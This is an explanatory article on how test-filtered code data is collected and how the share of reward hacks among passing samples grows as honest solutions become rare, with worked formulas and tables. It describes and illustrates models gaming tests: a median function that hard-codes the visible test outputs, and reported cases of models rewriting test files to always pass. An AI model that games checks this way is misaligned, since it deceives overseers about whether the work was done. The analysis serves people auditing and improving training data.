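# The share of reward hacks among test-passing samples when honest solutions are rare

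## How test-filtered data is collected and what counts as a hack

Language models learn to program partly from solutions that language models wrote. There are too many solutions to read one by one, so the people who collect them usually keep those that pass automatic tests. Each test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. A program that passes all its tests has usually done what the problem asked, but it may contain a mistake that the tests don't cover, or it may do only what is needed to pass them, which researchers call a *reward hack*. The number of hacks in the data depends heavily on how often the model can solve the problems honestly.

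### Collecting the data

Test-filtered data is usually collected through a procedure called *rejection sampling*. A collector takes a programming problem that comes with tests and has a model write n answers to it. Each complete answer is a *sample*. Models choose their words partly at random, so the samples differ, and some may work while others fail. The collector runs the tests on every sample and keeps only those that pass, which form the *accepted set*. After doing this for thousands of problems, the collector fine-tunes a model on the accepted set, training it further on pairs of problems and accepted answers so that it becomes more likely to write similar answers.

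*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls this a standard method for training agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, opening files and running commands as they go. Each sample is an agent's whole run, and the tests apply to the code changes it has made by the end.

The samples can come from the model that is later trained on them or from a stronger one. *RepoST* (2025) covers both. When a sample fails, it also gives the model the error message and another try, and adds the repaired function to the training data if it passes.

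The number of samples drawn per task varies a lot. The rejection-sampling baseline in *GiFT* (2025) draws 60 programs per problem description and fine-tunes on 8 of them. Agent runs are longer and cost more, and *FailForge* (2026) starts from five per task. In *Marathoner* (2026), a model called Kimi K3 worked on 53,000 tasks through three different agent programs. The stated criterion for keeping a run was that it passed every unit test, which left 40,820 runs (about a quarter, if each task got one run per agent program). A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, then trained on these runs, which *Marathoner* describes as "high-quality".

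*Best-of-n* draws n samples when a user asks for an answer and returns either one that passes the tests or the one with the highest score. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes this method, with unit tests as the usual way to choose among code samples. Best-of-n doesn't train a model, so a hack that gets through reaches only one user. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) mostly study this use, but they note that the same filter also curates training data.

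Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model that writes the samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating. For code, an answer counts as correct if it passes the tests. An exploit that earns the reward therefore tends to become more likely in the next round, and the rate of hacking can rise during training. In a round of rejection sampling, the model that writes the samples stays fixed, and the result is a file that someone can read before any training happens.

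### Three kinds of passing sample

Take an invented problem: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model can see two tests:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5, 9, 7, 1, 8]) == 7
```

A correct sample might look like this:

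```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The next program passes too:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

It goes wrong on lists of even length. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. Both tests happen to use lists of odd length, so it passes both. Any wrong sample that passes the tests is a *false positive*. This one is an *accidental false positive*, an honest but wrong attempt that passes because the tests are incomplete.

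Here is a third program that passes:

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    return 7
```

This program does not compute a median. It is an *exploit*, or hack, which is a false positive that passes by targeting the checker or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. This one targets the visible test cases. Other exploits target the checker by interfering with the code that runs the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Countdown-Code*, where a model has to write an arithmetic expression that combines some given numbers into a target number, and can edit the test file. When OpenAI's o4-mini could not find an expression, it occasionally cheated, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always returned True.

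Khalifa and colleagues distinguish hacks from bugs with two example programs. The one they call a hack is supposed to sum squares, but it returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3]`, 14 for `[1, 4, 9]` and 0 for every other input. The second program, for a different problem, sorts a list and caps each value correctly but omits a condition on the first element, and they call this a bug.

### Why the two wrong kinds need separate counts

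A test run gives the second and third median programs the same result. Many studies also treat them alike, because they count every passing sample that later turns out to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues count any program that passes a benchmark's original tests and fails a larger set. When they read ten such programs, they found logic slips, missed edge cases and slow code. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found that one in five "solved" patches from leading agents was wrong. They blame weak tests, which suggests the errors were accidents, but their count does not separate accidents from exploits.

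Some authors use the word "hacking" for the same mixture. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited a collection of training tasks and found that about a quarter of the passing patches were wrong. They describe patches that only look correct as a form of reward hacking. But the agent in their set-up never sees the tests, so it can hardly have hard-coded the answers to them, and most of the wrong patches are presumably accidental. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong fixes in data that other teams had already released for fine-tuning. One of its examples appears to be an ordinary bug, in which the code sets a web cookie for every subdomain when the relevant option should prevent that.

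The broadest definition comes from an anti-hacking policy that models received in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026). Under it, any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution is a hack. The median program that overlooks even-length inputs would therefore count as one. Khalifa and colleagues take the opposite view of ordinary programming problems, where passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". In their arithmetic task, they count every wrong answer that passes as a hack, because it can pass only if the model has tampered with the files.

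The main reason to separate accidental false positives from exploits is that their rates may change differently as problems get harder. To write a median function that fails only on even-length inputs, a model has to understand most of the problem. On problems far beyond its ability, such near misses should become rarer along with correct answers. Hard-coding two outputs takes the same few lines even when the model has no idea how to solve the problem. If so, exploits stay about as common on hard problems while correct answers and near misses become rarer. This is only an argument, though, and harder problems may also come with tests that are harder to game. A single combined false-positive rate can't show whether the argument is right.

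The remedies also differ. One extra test with an even-length list would remove both the accidental median program and the hard-coded one, but not a sample that rewrites the test file.

### The disputed border

Suppose the model forgets to sort. Its function returns whatever element sits in the middle of the list as given, which passes the second test by luck and fails the first. The model then adds two lines:

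```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

A program that begins as an honest attempt but ends with a special case for a test input would count as a hack under the definition in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that gives agents many opportunities to hack. The definition covers handling "some or all test cases" in a way that gives no general solution, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld note that agents frequently mix a general algorithm with hacks. They leave a grey area for what they call heuristic solutions, such as a program that used brute force on small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. They regard these as undesirable but not as blatant hacking, since a heuristic might be the best effort of a model that could not solve the problem.

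The share of hacks depends heavily on whether heuristic programs count. GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues used as a judge, marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacks on a strict count that excludes heuristics, and 25.3% with heuristics included. Most of the heuristic programs failed the visible tests, so filtering would have removed them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the published percentages imply that 70 runs passed the visible tests. Of these, 61 were legitimate and also passed the hidden tests, 2 were honest but too slow for the hidden tests, 1 was hard-coded and 6 were heuristic. Hacks therefore make up 1 in 70 of the passing runs on the strict count, or 7 in 70 with heuristics included.

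*TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, treats signs of intent in the transcript, such as a remark about just making the test pass, as supporting evidence and never as primary evidence. That seems wise, because a special case does the same thing whatever the model's motive. A workable rule for wrong samples is to delete the special case and rerun the tests. If the sample now fails, it passed only because of the special case and is an exploit. The median program that doesn't sort its input is an exploit by this rule, because it fails the first test without its extra lines. The rule doesn't settle how to classify a program that returns 0 for all large inputs, since nothing in it refers to a particular test. An auditor does best to report such heuristics separately.

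Correct samples need no such rule, because an exploit has to be a false positive. In one *EvilGenie* run, the program calculated the right number, then compared it with known outputs solely to print the number of decimals the tests required. Gabor and colleagues do not count this as hacking, but they do count a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script and still submitted a correct program. That second sample is correct under the definition above, although a collector who trains on whole runs, including edits, might reasonably discard it.

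### Rates and shares

The following quantities are defined for one model on one problem. The *honest solve rate*, s, is the probability that a single sample is a correct solution and passes. The *hack rate*, h, is the probability that a single sample passes by an exploit, so failed attempts at cheating do not count. The *pass rate* is the probability that a sample passes for any reason, which is s + h if we ignore accidental false positives. The *hack share* is the fraction of passing samples that are exploits, or h / (s + h) under the same simplification. *Precision* is the fraction of passing samples that are correct. Both exploits and accidental false positives lower precision, so low precision alone does not show that a model has been cheating.

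A published "reward hacking rate" can be either h or the hack share. Gabor and colleagues divide by all runs. In their tests on ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues divide by the runs that passed the visible tests, reasoning that a model that fails everything would otherwise appear to have a hacking rate of zero. Two published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

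A *flawed problem* has tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers its honest solve rate s, sometimes to zero, for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, one problem in *EvilGenie* asks for a pair of numbers. For the input 1, any pair (A, 1) within the stated limits is correct, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1), so a model is very unlikely to pass honestly. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded test cases in four of nine problems with similar defects, compared with one of the 145 sound problems.

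Suppose a problem is sound but hard, and a model solves it honestly once in a thousand samples and passes by an exploit equally often. Successful hacks are then only 0.1% of the model's samples on this problem, but about half of the samples that pass the tests and are kept for training. How much does that matter once those samples are in a dataset with thousands of easier problems?

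## Working out the hack share on one problem

The hack share of a whole dataset is a sum over its problems, so the calculation starts with one. Suppose a model writes n samples for a single problem. On average, ns of them are correct and pass, and nh of them pass by an exploit. The collector keeps both groups, and n cancels when we divide the hacks by the total:

hack share = nh / (ns + nh) = h / (s + h)

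In terms of odds, the accepted set contains hacks and honest solutions in the ratio h to s. Here is what that gives for a model that passes by an exploit once in a thousand samples:

| Honest solve rate (s) | Hack rate (h) | Hacks to honest solutions | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

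The model cheats equally often in every row. The share rises only because honest solutions become rarer, and hacks become the majority once s falls below h. (Whether h really stays the same as problems get harder is a separate question.)

Solve rates this low do occur. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem, found many mathematics problems that the model could solve but only rarely did. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reused samples from that study and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27% across 128 problems but almost never solved 44 of them. If a set of coding problems had the same spread, putting the 27% average into the formula, with h at 0.1%, would give a hack share of 0.4%, which would badly underestimate the share on the hardest third.

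The accepted set also includes accidental false positives. Suppose that on the problem where s and h are both 0.1%, honest but wrong attempts pass 0.1% of the time as well. The hack share then falls from 50% to 33%, but precision falls by the same amount, so the data is worse.

The hack rate, h, is the product of how often the model tries an exploit and how often the attempt passes. A model that tries to cheat in 1% of its samples and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts has the same h as one that tries in 0.1% and always succeeds. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a similar product in reinforcement learning, with language models as judges instead of tests. In all 12 training runs that ended with the model exploiting a loophole, the product identified the right one. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 of the 12, and the model's attempt rate alone in only 2. An auditor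 who only counts attempts, or only looks for weak tests, examines just one of the two factors that determine h.

### Why good tests can still give a bad accepted set

The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease. Even if a test gives the right answer for 99% of healthy people, most of the people who test positive may be healthy, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. The fraction of positives who have the disease is the test's *positive predictive value*. Precision is the equivalent for samples, the fraction of test-passing samples that are correct.

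To write it out, let c be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that a correct sample passes, and f the chance that a wrong sample passes. A sample is correct and passes with probability ct, which is just s. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − c)f, which equals h if every false positive is an exploit. So:

precision = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

Suppose a collector draws 100,000 samples for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries. About 100 samples are correct and 99,900 are wrong. The tests pass all the correct samples and 1% of the wrong ones (f = 1%), so they accept 999 wrong samples. The accepted set therefore holds 1,099 samples, and its precision is 9.1%. To reach a precision of 90%, the tests could pass only 11 of the 99,900 wrong samples, or about one in 9,000.

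Stroebl and colleagues modeled resampling using numbers they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B on the coding benchmark HumanEval+. Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, is therefore 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, although the tests are equally strict on both.

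Ranking two models as sources of data by f alone can put them in the wrong order. Iyengar found that wrong programs from GPT-4o passed HumanEval's original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong. Both results can hold because a strong model writes so few wrong programs that even a high pass rate for them adds little to the accepted set. Both papers call their figure a false positive rate, but Iyengar divides by the number of wrong samples, while Stroebl and colleagues divide by the number of passing samples.

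The formula also accounts for flawed problems through t. Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a hundred samples, but the tests reject nine out of ten correct solutions. Then s is 0.1%, and an exploit that passes 0.1% of the time would account for half of the accepted samples. The broken tests would make the problem look very hard to the collector.

Using odds reduces the calculation to one multiplication. Before testing, the odds that a sample is correct are c to 1 − c. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that passing a test multiplies these odds by t / f. This is Bayes' theorem in the form medical statisticians use. In the example with 100,000 samples, the odds start at 1 to 999, and passing multiplies them by 100, which gives roughly 1 to 10.

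This form makes it easy to calculate the effect of a second check. If half the accepted samples are hacks, and the second check passes every honest solution but only a tenth of the hacks, the odds of an honest solution rise from 1:1 to 10:1 and the hack share falls from 50% to 9.1%. A third check of the same quality would lower it to 1%.

That last step only works if the checks make their mistakes independently, and they often don't. A program with hard-coded answers for two inputs will pass any number of further tests that use the same two inputs. Language models that judge answers also share mistakes. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Another judge of the same type would probably accept many of those answers too.

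### More samples do not change the share

Drawing more samples on one problem does not raise the expected share of hacks among those that pass, as long as the samples are independent and are filtered only by whether they pass. Drawing a thousand samples gives the model more chances to cheat, but it increases the chances to solve the problem in the same proportion.

The calculation at the start of this section divided one average by another, which isn't quite a proof, because the average of a ratio can differ from the ratio of the averages. But the proof is short:

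1. Take any sample that passed. The probability that it is a hack is h / (s + h).
2. The samples are independent, so the results of the other samples do not change this probability.
3. If k samples passed, the expected number of hacks among them is therefore k × h / (s + h). Dividing by k gives an expected share of h / (s + h).
4. This is the same for every k from 1 upwards. A larger n makes large values of k more likely, but the expected share is the same for all of them, so n drops out.

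*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for false positives in general and calls the probability "formally independent of N". Stroebl and colleagues likewise call sampling "a memoryless process". Rao, Yu and colleagues also explain that a larger n can still raise the share across a whole dataset, because it brings in harder problems.

The result also holds for someone who keeps drawing until one sample passes and then stops. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that the expected correctness of an answer found this way converges to the precision of the check as the number of allowed tries grows. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a limited number of tries. In the notation used here, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

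s / (s + h) × (1 − (1 − s − h)^n)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that at least one sample passes. When s and h are both 0.1%, the precision stays at one half, while the chance of a pass rises from 2% with 10 samples to 18% with 100 and 86% with 1,000. Once a sample has passed, further sampling cannot improve the expected result. Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass saved 5 to 25% of the budget on a set of competition problems without reducing success.

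What n does change is how far the accepted set can stray from the expected share. If only one sample passes, the share has to be 0% or 100%. The worst outcome for a collector is an accepted set that contains nothing but hacks. To get its probability, start with the chance that none of the n samples is an honest solution, (1 − s)^n, and subtract the chance that nothing passes at all, (1 − s − h)^n:

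chance of only hacks = (1 − s)^n − (1 − s − h)^n

With s and h both at 0.1%, the possible outcomes are:

| Samples drawn (n) | Nothing passes | Only hacks pass | Only honest solutions pass | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.9% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

At a thousand samples, there is a 23% chance that the collector keeps only hacks from this problem. The chance peaks at 25%, at around 700 samples, and then falls as an honest solution becomes more likely to appear. The expected hack share is 50% in every row. But a collector who drew 100 samples and got a pass will almost always have only one type of solution, with nothing to compare it against. At 10,000 samples, the collector will have about ten hacks and ten honest solutions.

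When honest solutions are rarer, the passing samples are much more likely to all be hacks. If s is 0.01% and h stays at 0.1%, the samples that pass in a set of a thousand are all hacks 57% of the time and all honest 3.5% of the time.

### Keeping the highest score

This changes if the collector ranks the samples and keeps the top one. The ranking might use another model's score or something as simple as speed or length. In the median example, the hard-coded program has four lines and the correct one has six, so a collector who prefers short programs would choose the hack.

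Take the extreme case in which every successful exploit outscores every honest solution. One exploit among the n samples is then enough to win, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^n

With h at 0.1%, this probability is 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The honest solve rate doesn't appear in the formula, so with 1,000 samples, a model that solves the problem half the time would still return a hack in 63% of cases. Choosing at random among its passing samples would return a hack only 0.2% of the time. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of samples.

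The opposite extreme is a score that ranks every honest solution above every hack. If the collector ranks only samples that passed the tests, it keeps a hack only when hacks passed and no honest solution did, so the chance of keeping one is the "only hacks" probability from before. The next table shows, for each rule, the chance that a collector keeping one sample ends up with a hack, with h at 0.1% and 1,000 samples.

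| Honest solve rate (s) | Random choice among passes | Exploits score highest | Honest solutions score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 63% | about 0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 63% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 63% | 57% |

The random-choice figures in the last two rows are below the hack shares of 50% and 90.9% because sometimes no sample passes. The choice of rule matters a lot when the model is good at the problem, but hardly at all when honest solutions are very rare, since there is usually no honest solution to choose.

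Real scores fall between the extremes. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the accuracy of highest-score selection converges to the precision among the very highest-scoring samples, which can be better or worse than the precision among all accepted ones. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score gave 86 to 93% accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for answers that a judge had accepted. On a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge.

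A small trial may not reveal the problem. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the accuracy of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. This is the same expression as before, with δ in place of h, and it stays small until n gets near 1/δ. For an exploit with h at 0.1%, a trial with 50 samples would pick the hack about 5% of the time, but scaling up to 1,000 samples would raise that to about 63%.

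Gui and colleagues also looked for such faults in public collections of answers, using scores from learned reward models. They found few cases where drawing more answers made the selected one worse, all in code generation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the collections held 32 answers per question, and an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear in only about 3% of groups that size.

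One possible remedy is to choose at random among the high scorers, with better scores more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with robot-control models and found that it helped only modestly. Someone collecting code can more simply choose at random among the samples that pass, which brings the hack share back to h / (s + h).

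### When samples are not independent

The proof that n doesn't matter assumes that every sample has the same s and h, regardless of what happened to earlier samples. Retries with feedback, like those in *RepoST*, break this assumption because error messages often include the expected output, which the model can then hard-code.

Suppose that s is 1% on every attempt, while h is 0.1% on the first attempt and 1% on every retry, because the model then knows the expected outputs. With a single attempt, the hack share is 9.1%. If the model may retry until it passes, up to five attempts in total, the share is 45%. These numbers are invented, and feedback could also lower the share, since an error message helps a model fix an honest mistake. Feedback raises the share only if it raises h by a larger factor than s. There is at least some reason to worry about this, since Wahi cites earlier research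 in which models began to exploit a score through feedback and repeated revision, without further training.

Agent runs can also affect each other through shared files. If one agent rewrites the test script to always report success, and later agents start from the same files, every later sample will pass whatever it contains. If h is 0.1% and all exploits are of this type, there is a 63% chance of at least one such rewrite in a thousand runs. Starting each run from a fresh copy of the files prevents this. Retries are harder to fix because their purpose is to use feedback, but a collector can record which attempt produced each accepted sample and calculate the hack share separately for first attempts and retries.

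## Choosing how many samples to draw and how many to keep

Drawing more samples doesn't change the expected hack share on any single problem, but it can change the share in the whole dataset a lot. Suppose a collector keeps one passing sample per problem. After a few draws, nearly every easy problem has its sample, and few of those samples are hacks. Further draws then add samples almost entirely from hard problems, where a much larger share of passing samples are hacks. If the collector instead keeps every passing sample, easy problems continue to add samples too, and the overall hack share stays the same.

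### An example with 1,000 problems

Take an invented set of 1,000 problems in three groups. The hack rate, h, is 0.1% on all of them.

| Group | Problems | Honest solve rate (s) | Hack share on each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 300 | 5% | 2.0% |
| Hard | 100 | 0.1% | 50% |

The simplest rule is to keep every sample that passes. With 100 samples per problem, the model writes 100,000 samples and about 31,610 of them pass. About 100 of those are hacks, so the hack share is 0.3%. With 10,000 samples per problem, these counts are all a hundred times larger, so the share is still 0.3%.

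Another common rule is to keep one passing sample per problem, either the first or a random one. The chance that a problem has any passing sample to offer is 1 − (1 − s − h)^n. Multiplying this by the number of problems in a group gives the number of samples kept, and multiplying again by the group's hack share gives the number of hacks:

| Group | Kept at n = 100 | Hacks | Kept at n = 10,000 | Hacks |
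|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600.0 | 1.2 | 600.0 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 298.4 | 5.9 | 300.0 | 5.9 |
| Hard | 18.1 | 9.1 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| All | 916.5 | 16.1 | 1,000.0 | 57.1 |

Increasing the budget from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raises the share of hacks among accepted samples from 1.8% to 5.7%. This adds about 83 accepted samples, and 41 of them are hacks.

Keeping every pass gives a much lower overall share of hacks, 0.3%, but half of the accepted samples from the 100 hard problems are hacks under both rules. The overall share is lower because 95% of the samples accepted by keeping every pass come from the easy group. At 100 samples per problem, about 20 of the 31,610 accepted samples come from hard problems, and 10 of those are hacks.

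### Late passes are more likely to be hacks

The same effect shows up in how long a problem took to produce its first pass. In the example, the chance that a problem's first passing sample is a hack depends on when it appeared:

| Attempt that passed first | Chance that it is a hack |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3% |
| 11th | 2.9% |
| 51st | 8.7% |
| 101st | 34% |
| 201st | 50% |

The failures are evidence that a problem is hard, but they don't make the model more likely to cheat. About 83 problems still have no pass after 100 samples, and 82 of those are hard.

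Rao and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems where only the nth attempt passes. They assume that wrong answers pass the checker at the same rate on every problem and that, before any sampling, every solve rate is equally likely. The expected chance that the pass is a false positive then always rises with n.

Rao and colleagues also tested it on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program checked only whether the final answer matched. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then read 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group they came from. They rejected 28% of the answers to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also judged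 1,000 answers per group. Their rejection rates were much lower but also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

These percentages don't measure the share of hacks, because the human readers judged the reasoning as well as the answer. Many of the rejected samples may be lucky guesses or correct results with a gap in the argument. The direction still agrees with the calculation.

In another experiment, which is closer to an exploit, they replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems, so that a correct answer would normally fail and a wrong answer of 0 would pass. Llama 3.1 8B found an answer that matched a corrupted label in 4.3% of cases with two samples per problem, and in 28.1% with 16. Anyone collecting samples on a problem set with some flawed tests should expect something similar, because extra samples give the model more chances to find an answer those tests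 wrongly accept.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grades with manual ones at several sampling budgets. It found a gap between them at every budget, but did not report that the gap widened as the budget grew. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### What each rule is good for

Keeping every pass makes the most of the computing budget. In the example, it takes about three draws to get one accepted sample, and the collector gets many different solutions to most problems. But the resulting set is unbalanced, so a model trained on it spends 95% of its training time on problems it could already solve half the time.

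Keeping one pass per problem gives every solved problem the same weight. It also lets the collector stop sampling a problem as soon as one sample passes. With a limit of 100 attempts per problem, stopping early takes about 16,100 draws instead of 100,000.

With early stopping, the expected number of hacks is h times the number of draws, because each draw has a 0.1% chance (h) of being a hack that passes and the collector keeps whatever passes first. For 16,100 draws, that is 16 hacks. Raising the limit to 10,000 attempts brings the total to 57,100 draws and 57 hacks. The additional 41,000 draws yield about 42 honest solutions, so each honest solution takes nearly a thousand draws and comes with roughly one hack.

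Both rules cover the same number of problems, if "covered" means having at least one accepted sample. That count can mislead because an accepted sample may be a hack. At 10,000 attempts in the example, all 1,000 problems are covered, but the one-pass rule keeps only a hack for 57 of them.

**Capping the number per problem.** Many collectors do something in between and keep up to a fixed number of passes per problem. The baseline in *GiFT*, with its limit of eight, is one example. Here is the hack share in the 1,000-problem set if the collector chooses at random among the passes:

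| Samples per problem (n) | Every pass | At most ten per problem | One per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

A cap raises the share of reward hacks because it discards passing samples only from easy problems, where nearly all passes are honest. At 100 samples per problem, a cap of ten reduces the easy group's contribution from about 30,000 samples to 6,000, while the hard group still contributes 20.

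Once n is large enough for every problem to reach the cap, all problems have equal weight and the hack share is the average of each problem's hack share. Here that average is 5.7%, whether the cap is one or ten. A larger cap only raises the n needed to reach it. A collector who wants to raise n and keep the same cap should recalculate the share, even if an audit at the old n found very few hacks.

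**Requiring more than one pass.** A collector can also drop problems with too few passes. In the example with 100 samples per problem, dropping problems with only one pass cuts the share of reward hacks under the one-pass rule from 1.8% to 0.9%. It also removes 25 problems, 16 of them hard.

The required number of passes has to grow with the number of samples, n. At 10,000 samples, a hard problem has about 20 passes, so requiring two removes almost no hard problems. Requiring at least 1% of the samples to pass would remove the whole hard group and lower the share of reward hacks to 0.8%. The share rises with n because keeping any problem with at least one pass sets a minimum pass rate of 1/n, which falls as n grows.

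A minimum pass rate may remove the problems the model could learn most from. If those problems matter, the collector can keep them and check their accepted samples separately. At 10,000 samples, the one-pass rule leaves 100 accepted samples in the hard group, which is few enough to read, and these include 50 of the 57 hacks.

### The order of the draws

A collector with a fixed budget also has to decide which problem to try next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this and names building training sets as one use. One is to keep sampling a problem until it is solved and then move on. The other, which the paper calls Reset-and-Discard, is to try each problem once per round and remove it from the pool once it is solved.

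Reset-and-Discard provably solves at least as many distinct problems for any budget, and it works best with one attempt per round. This is because a problem that remains unsolved after several attempts is probably hard, so the next attempt is better used on another problem. The method reportedly yields large savings on coding, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, including real software issues. Its advantage also holds for imperfect tests, as long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than one.

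They want to solve more problems, but the order of the draws also affects the hack share. Suppose the collector in the example has 16,100 draws. If it goes through the problems in rounds, it runs out after about 100 rounds with 917 accepted samples, of which 16 are hacks (1.8%). If it works on each problem until a sample passes, it also accepts 16 hacks, because the number of draws is the same. But most of the draws go to the few hard problems it reaches, so it finishes fewer than 300 problems and the hack share is between 5 and 6%.

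Rounds only postpone the problem, because both orders give the same 5.7% if the collector continues until every problem has a pass. But rounds do give the collector a natural place to stop, which is when the number of new problems solved per round gets close to what hacks alone would produce. After 200 failures on each hard problem in the example, a round brings in an average of about 0.13 new passes, including 0.07 hacks.

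### The evidence from HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues measured the rise on real code in 2024, using two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered samples with the original tests, then used much larger extended test sets to catch false positives. The models wrote at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Command Light, a weak model, wrote 1,000 per HumanEval task, but many tasks still had no passing sample.

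The models are old now, and most of the false positives are probably honest mistakes rather than exploits. But the arithmetic is the same for both, and the experiment shows what it gives for real distributions of difficulty.

To study the effect of the number of attempts, K, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 samples per HumanEval task and put them in 1,000 different random orders. For each order, they accepted the first passing program, if any, among the first K samples, which is the one-pass rule with early stopping. The proportion of false positives among the accepted programs increased with K.

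They attribute this to the distribution of task difficulty. A model solved many tasks nearly every time and many others almost never, with few in between. A few attempts were enough to solve the easy tasks. The remaining tasks were hard, and a pass on them was more likely to be false.

The false positive rate rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues write that they found no intuitive reason for the difference. A weaker model may have fewer easy tasks, so its early passes are already less reliable and there is less room for the later ones to be worse. In the 1,000-problem example, removing the easy and medium groups would make the share 50% at every budget.

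The tests were also better on some tasks than on others. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the difference between strong and weak models largely to a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analyzed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. A task's high false positive rate may therefore be due to its weak tests as much as its difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues also left out 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, because they suspected those tests were faulty. This is sensible, but it could also have removed some tasks where every pass really was false.

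### How many attempts are worth making

More attempts produce more correct programs but also more false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests. The best number of attempts, K, therefore depends on how harmful a false positive is. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and did not count computing time. With no penalty, more attempts can only help. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. If the penalty is high enough, the best K is zero, because even the first attempt loses more than it gains on average.

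Their appendix explains this with the earlier figures for Llama 3.1 8B (it solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones, and a quarter of its wrong programs pass). On HumanEval, 58% of the tasks are easy for it, so the probability that a task is hard starts at 42%. By Bayes' theorem, that probability rises to 83% after one rejected attempt and 97% after two.

Working through these numbers gives the prospects of each attempt, provided that all earlier ones failed:

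| Attempt | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2nd | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3rd | 15% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 4th | 13% | 22% | 0.62 |

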